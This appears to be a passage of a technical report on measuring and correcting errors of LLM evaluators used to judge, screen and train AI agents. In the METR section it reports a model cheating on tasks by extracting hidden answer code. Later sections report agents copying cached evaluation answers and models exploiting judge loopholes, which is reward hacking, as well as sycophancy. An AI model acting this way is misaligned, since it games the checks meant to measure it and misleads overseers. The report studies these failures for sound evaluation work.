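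Research on chatbots has repeatedly found self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), connected it to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so an evaluator that favours predictable text would also favour text from its own family. The effect varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated a positive bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for weaker Claude models, and a negative bias for Llama 3 8B.

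To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a gold score from the score that an evaluator gives its own answer. *GAUGE* needs no gold scores, because it compares two evaluators on the same agents:

(Claude's score − GPT's score on Claude agents) − (Claude's score − GPT's score on other agents)

Agent quality cancels within each bracket, and any general difference in the evaluators' strictness cancels between the brackets. The result was 0.75 on a seven-point scale. This is evidence of self-preference, but we can't tell from it which of the two evaluators is biased. The bias did not change the agreement on agent rankings, which had a correlation of 0.92.

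*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found a similar pattern in complaint handling. Each of the four evaluators favored its own model family most, though GPT-5's preference for its own family was the weakest. Differences in agent quality can't easily explain this, because the four families can't all be the best.

Two other agent studies found no such bias. Jang and colleagues compared their main evaluator, GPT-5.4 Mini, with Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of runs by GPT agents, and Gemini passed more runs in every set, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. On a Claude agent's runs, GPT-5.4 Mini was the more lenient of the two, passing 39.1% against Gemini's 35.2%, so it isn't simply stricter with every agent. The *GAUGE* comparison therefore gives about −7 points here, the opposite of self-preference. Human labels also show no favouritism. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 11 of 32 runs by its own model, where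 people passed 13, and 13 of 32 Gemini runs, where people passed 15.

Pisupati and colleagues found no significant difference between the rates at which evaluators flagged their own family and another. Their test didn't allow for one agent making more errors than the other, but the published counts for τ-bench make that possible:

| Evaluator | Flags on the GPT agent | Flags on the Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
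| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 218 | 157 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 219 | 206 |
| Qwen3-235B | 117 | 87 |

At high effort, GPT-OSS raised 1.86 times as many flags as Qwen3 on the GPT agent's runs and 1.80 times as many on the Qwen agent's runs. If each evaluator flagged agents from its own model family less readily, the first ratio would be clearly lower than the second. At low effort, the ratios were 1.87 and 2.37, which suggests self-preference, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

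The type of judgement may explain much of the conflict. *GAUGE* and the complaint study used graded scores for conversations, where style can affect the result. Jang and colleagues asked whether an agent had completed specific actions, and their evaluator read mostly screenshots and taps, which show little of a model's writing style. Pisupati and colleagues asked for specific errors. This can't fully explain the conflict, because *Who Judges Matters* also cites a study that found same-family preference under detailed rubrics. The studies also used different models, and the samples that showed no clear effect are too small to rule out a moderate one.

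A team that compares agents from two companies can guard against evaluator bias with fairly little effort by using an evaluator from each company and treating the order of two agents as settled only if both evaluators rank them in the same order.

### Whether panels and more reasoning help

A panel of different models should outperform repeated calls to one model if the models make different errors. On MobileJudgeBench, the errors of the two models in the earlier table overlap far more than they would if they were independent. Both models accepted 17 of the same failed runs, whereas independent errors would give about three (18 × 71 / 439). Rejecting any run that either model rejects would therefore remove 54 of Qwen's 71 wrong acceptances, but only one of GPT-5-mini's 18.

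Wang and colleagues consider the shared cases ambiguous, and a few of the human labels may be wrong. Both models also tended to accept a screen that looked right without checking its content, and a vote can't correct a weakness that all the voters share. But these are the hardest cases in the benchmark, so a panel might help more on ordinary runs.

More reasoning has mixed effects. Plan-RewardBench includes two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

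| Type of task | Pairs | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | 65.7% | 78.9% |
| No suitable tool | 275 | 59.8% | 67.4% |
| Single-turn planning, easy | 144 | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| Single-turn planning, hard | 158 | 71.4% | 60.1% |
| Average over all seven categories | – | 69.5% | 68.6% |

The averages are similar with and without reasoning because large changes in both directions cancel out. The developers trained the two versions differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes. GPT-OSS gives clearer evidence of reasoning's effect, because Pisupati and colleagues changed only its reasoning effort, and far fewer of its flags were wrong at high effort. A team should therefore test the effect of more reasoning separately on each kind of fault it cares about.

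### A short audit

Suppose the refund desk has 200 of its own runs, each labelled by people. It can look for most of these errors in five steps:

1. Repeat the call. Give the evaluator exactly the same input twice and count the verdicts that change. This measures random error and is the baseline for the next three steps.
2. Swap the order, if the evaluator compares runs. If repeats change 4% of verdicts and swaps change 15%, order probably accounts for about 11 points.
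3. Change the model. Use an evaluator from another family and compare the two separately for each agent, as in *GAUGE*.
4. Remove the agent's reasoning and closing message. Where the verdict changes, check the account against the tool results.
5. Compare error rates by length, agent, language and type of task. Compare long and short runs only within the same type of task.

The first four steps don't need human labels, because they compare verdicts with each other. Labels are still useful there, since a changed verdict doesn't show which verdict was right. The fifth step requires labels and needs the most data. With 50 runs in each group, a gap between error rates of 10% and 20% could easily be due to chance, so the shop should confirm any gap on new runs before it changes the evaluator. It should also test the changed evaluator on runs that weren't used to choose the change.

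## Using the verdicts to report failures, screen runs and train agents

The refund desk's evaluator misses a quarter of the faulty runs and flags a tenth of the clean ones. The harm from these errors depends on how the shop uses the verdicts. A formula can correct much of the error in a reported failure rate, and reviewers can catch some screening errors. Training is the riskiest use, because an agent can learn to repeat the faults the evaluator misses.

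### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose the evaluator flags 265 of the shop's 2,000 runs, or 13.25%. If π is the true share of faulty runs, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the expected flagged share p is

p = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

If an evaluator with a recall of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 flags 13.25% of runs, the share of runs that are faulty is (0.1325 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. Reporting the flagged share as the failure rate would therefore give a figure 2.65 times too high.

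Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that audits models for authoritarian leanings, uses the same formula.

At these error rates, the flagged share is correct when about 29% of runs are faulty, too high when fewer are and too low when more are. It also understates differences between agents. If one agent fails in 5% of its runs and another in 15%, their flagged shares differ by 6.5 points instead of 10.

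### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop knows its evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate only from the runs that people labelled. If they labelled m₁ faulty runs and m₀ clean ones, and the evaluator then judged n new runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + π² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (r − f)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the new runs, the estimate of recall and the estimate of the false-alarm rate. For the shop, with 2,000 new runs and a true rate of 5%, the formula gives these intervals:

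| How the shop gets its estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected verdicts, with recall and false-alarm rate known exactly | 2.7% to 7.3% |
| Corrected verdicts, with both estimated from 60 faulty and 140 clean runs | 0 to 12.7% |
| Corrected verdicts, with both estimated from 60 faulty and 1,000 clean runs | 1.4% to 8.6% |
| People label 200 of the new runs at random, without the evaluator | 2.0% to 8.0% |

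In the second row, about 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, so labelling more clean runs would reduce it, while judging more runs would barely help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to see which of the two error rates needs more labels.

In the last row, 200 human labels give a narrower interval on their own than when the shop uses them to correct 2,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the evaluator is worth using. An evaluator that is equally accurate on faulty and clean runs must be about 85% accurate when half the runs are faulty, and about 96% accurate when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

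A shop can also combine the two sources. People label a random sample of the new runs, and the evaluator judges all of them:

estimate = share that people find faulty + λ × (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the sample)

This method is called PPI++, and λ is a weight that minimises the variance. If the sample contains unusually few flagged runs, the second term raises the estimate. At the refund desk, PPI++ would narrow the interval only slightly, from 3.0 points either side to 2.8, about as much as 40 extra human labels would.

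With the correction formula, the shop can reuse old labels even if the share of faulty runs changes, as long as the evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate don't. PPI++ requires more labelling because it needs labels from the runs that the shop is measuring, but it still works if recall and the false-alarm rate differ between agents.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by r − f magnifies every error in the numerator. For the refund desk, r − f is 0.65, so errors are multiplied by about 1.5. With a recall of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19, the factor would be nearly 5. The estimate can also be negative. If the refund desk's evaluator flagged only 8% of runs, the formula would give −3%, a sign that the false-alarm rate has changed or that the samples are too small.

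Error rates measured on planted faults can also mislead. Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator caught planted early stops nearly twice as often as natural ones, so using the planted rate in the formula would leave nearly half of the natural ones uncounted.

Comparisons between agents can also mislead if the evaluator's error rates differ from one agent to another. Suppose the shop tests a new agent that also fails in 5% of its runs, but whose unfamiliar style raises the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.13. The evaluator flags 16.1% of its runs. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimated failure rate of 9.4%, so the new agent seems to fail almost twice as often as the old one.

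Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an r − f of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

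Checking that r − f is similar for both models is sensible, but the comparison can still be wrong. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in r − f was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Fiedler recommends that a report on LLM-judged results include:

- whether the figures are raw or corrected, and by which method;
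- how many labels the correction used, and whether they came from each model separately;
- the judge's error rates, with intervals;
- for a comparison, how much r − f differs between the models;
- what sources of randomness the final interval covers.

The bootstrap is a practical way to get that interval. It resamples both the labelled runs and the newly judged ones with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the corrected rate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

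*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate a model's failure rate from a few human labels and many judge labels. If a company only needs to know whether the failure rate exceeds a limit such as 10%, it can use the statistical test in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which allows for the judge's errors.

### How a fault label changed METR's result

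None of these methods helps if people disagree about how to score a fault. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more of it from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

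| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

All three rows use the same detected attempts, so improving the detector wouldn't show which row to use. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

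Errors in detection would add to the uncertainty. Under the standard method, a cheating attempt that METR missed would count as a success, and a few of these on a long task could change the estimate considerably. METR published the result under each treatment of cheating, which at least shows readers how much the estimate depends on that choice.

### Choosing which runs to review

For screening, the shop has to choose the score above which a run goes to a person. Suppose a missed fault costs $40 more than one that staff catch, and reviewing a clean run wastes $4 of their time. Of the 2,000 runs, 100 are faulty, and the shop has measured the evaluator at three cut-offs:

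| Cut-off | Faults missed | False alarms | Cost of missed faults | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 38 | $2,000 | $152 | $2,152 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 190 | $1,000 | $760 | $1,760 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 570 | $400 | $2,280 | $2,680 |

The middle cut-off, 0.5, is the cheapest of the three. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 6 false alarms for each extra fault caught, which is worthwhile because a missed fault costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Lowering it further, to 0.2, adds about 25 false alarms for each extra fault caught, which costs more than it saves. If a missed fault cost more than about $100, the 0.2 cut-off would be the cheapest.

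The same reasoning gives a rule for a single run. If the chance that it is faulty is q, skipping the review costs 40q on average and doing it costs 4(1 − q). A review is worthwhile when

q > 4 / (4 + 40) ≈ 9%

Here q is the real chance of a fault, which can be far from the evaluator's stated score. In the table, only about 4% of runs scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 are faulty, so the shop should let them pass.

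A cut-off that works for one evaluator may not suit another. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate cut-off for each judge in each test environment, because judges use different parts of the same 0 to 10 scale. The shop may also want separate cut-offs for different faults, since a skipped identity check can do far more harm than a clumsy apology.

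### Spot checks and revalidation

To find out what the evaluator misses, staff should also read a random sample of the runs that passed, mixed in with the flagged ones so that they don't know which is which. Even if they find no faults in 100 passed runs, there could still be about 50 faulty runs among the 1,735 that passed.

The shop can use its time better by checking a larger share of the doubtful runs. Suppose staff read one in five of the runs that score between 0.2 and 0.5, and one in fifty of those below 0.2. Each fault found in the higher band stands for 5 missed faults, and each one in the lower band stands for 50. Because one fault in the lower band changes the estimate so much, the shop should combine several weeks of checks. The lower band is still worth reading because it may contain kinds of fault that nobody thought to put in the evaluator's instructions.

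The measured error rates also go out of date. What the shop has to redo depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What the shop can reuse | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's model, its instructions or the software that runs it | The labelled runs | Usually nothing, because the shop can run the evaluator on the same runs again |
| The agent | The evaluator and the policy | Label a sample of the new agent's runs |
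| The policy | The recorded runs | Relabel the runs to which the changed rule applies |

Even a software update justifies a retest, as the shift in the flag rates of Mohammadi's reply-only evaluator showed.

If developers keep adjusting the evaluator until it does well on the labelled runs, those runs become a less reliable test of how it will do on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them in only 51.9%.

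### Why training finds the evaluator's mistakes

When an evaluator's verdicts serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the agent's current behaviour is a poor guide to what will happen later in training. Suppose an agent attempts a hard kind of task 100 times. It succeeds 20 times and fails honestly 79 times, and the evaluator judges all 99 of these attempts correctly. In the remaining attempt, the agent does none of the work but words its reply in a way that fools the evaluator nine times out of ten.

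At this point about 96% of the rewards go to real successes, so the evaluator looks excellent. But the agent earns a reward on only about 21% of its attempts, and it could raise that to 90% by using the trick every time. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so it can push the agent towards using the trick more often, even if nobody intends it.

This problem predates LLM agents. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied it, and Wang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that imperfect reward models degrade performance predictably. *Overoptimisation* means continuing to raise the evaluator's score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Choosing the best of several attempts, as Scout does, also favours attempts that the evaluator overrates, but it doesn't change the agent.

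A mistake can influence training only if the agent makes it and the evaluator accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the rates of these two events, multiplied together, predict which loophole a model exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems, using LLM judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited a loophole, the first loophole it exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's false acceptance rate alone predicted the first loophole in only 6 of these runs.

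Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group and so gets a large advantage. The researchers had taught the model the worthless answers beforehand, and runs without that preparation showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which loophole a model is likely to exploit first, but not how often loopholes become a problem in ordinary training.

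In seven of Mohammadi's 60 natural runs, the step-checking evaluator accepted an early stop. Training that agent on those verdicts would have rewarded stopping early in about 12% of runs from the start.

### What happened to trained models

Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, on the easy tasks in the AndroidWorld test suite. They compared rewards from the suite's own rule-based checker with rewards from their simple judging method, run with three different models. The checker also measured the final success rates.

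| Source of reward | Agreement with people | Success on easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards performed better. But the checker had an unfair advantage, because its agent trained on the same signal that later graded it. The computing time that Wang and colleagues report also implies that they did only one training run per reward and used the three random seeds for testing, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

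This matters for their comparison of GPT-5.2 and Qwen, which were equally accurate but made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 called a run successful, it was right 93.7% of the time, against 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did slightly better at the best checkpoint, but the two agents tied at the end of training. The first result suggests that wrongly accepting failures does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting successes. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues rightly call the evidence only suggestive.

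A judge's systematic errors during training can change how a model responds to questions it wasn't trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 if a judge accepted the answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for declining. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training.

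To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. With a moderately strict grader, the model declined to give 5% of the capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them. Isolated mistakes had much less effect. When a judge wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the model mostly learned to give that answer only to that question.

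A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because all five shared the same doubt. The loss also didn't show up in overall accuracy or the share of declined questions. These models answered single questions and used no tools, but a similar loss is plausible at the refund desk. If an evaluator wrongly flags most refunds with a restocking fee, training on its verdicts might teach the agent to escalate every such order. The shop would notice only if it compared results for each type of order before and after training.

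*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found cached results of earlier evaluations in their workspace and repeated the expected answer word for word. Better isolation would have prevented this exploit, but not another in which a change with no real content raised the score by matching the judge's phrasing.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) covers three partial remedies: a reward model that keeps training on the agent's newest runs, an evaluator that checks the live environment directly, and agents that learn to collect evidence of their own success. It still describes robustness under long training as an open problem. Developers can also use code for every check that code can do, and have people label a random sample of runs at intervals during training. If the evaluator's acceptance rate climbs from 30% to 60% while the success rate measured by people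 rises only from 30% to 35%, the developer should stop training.

### Telling the agent about the evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead propose keeping the flawed feedback but adding a plain-language description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model has learned to fit its behaviour to the description, and will therefore behave as the better evaluator would want.

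Their first test used political writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on text labelled with its slant, progressive or conservative, and then asked for responses under the label "unbiased".

| Training | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Slanted text without labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted text with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted text with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels therefore recovered almost half of what was lost in the slanted training. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the extra text alone didn't cause the recovery. Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect because a Claude model graded the responses and a closely related one had written the training text.

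The second test more closely resembles using a flawed evaluator. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correctly disagreeing with the user always earned a reward of 1, while wrongly agreeing earned s, a score for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label gave the model its value. At test time, the label described an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all.

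After training with labels, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% after training without them. But the results varied widely between training runs. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond to the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

This test was also easier than it may seem, because part of the training already rewarded honesty. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer earned more than the sycophantic one, and the labels indicated when this was so. A harder test would be to reward sycophancy in every training example and check whether the label for a strict evaluator still produced honest answers.

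Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small demonstrations on single-turn tasks and leave agents to future work. To use the method at the refund desk, a developer would have to know the evaluator's weaknesses well enough to describe them. It is easy to write that the evaluator reads only the final reply, but before Mohammadi's tests nobody would have known to write that it accepts most invented promises.
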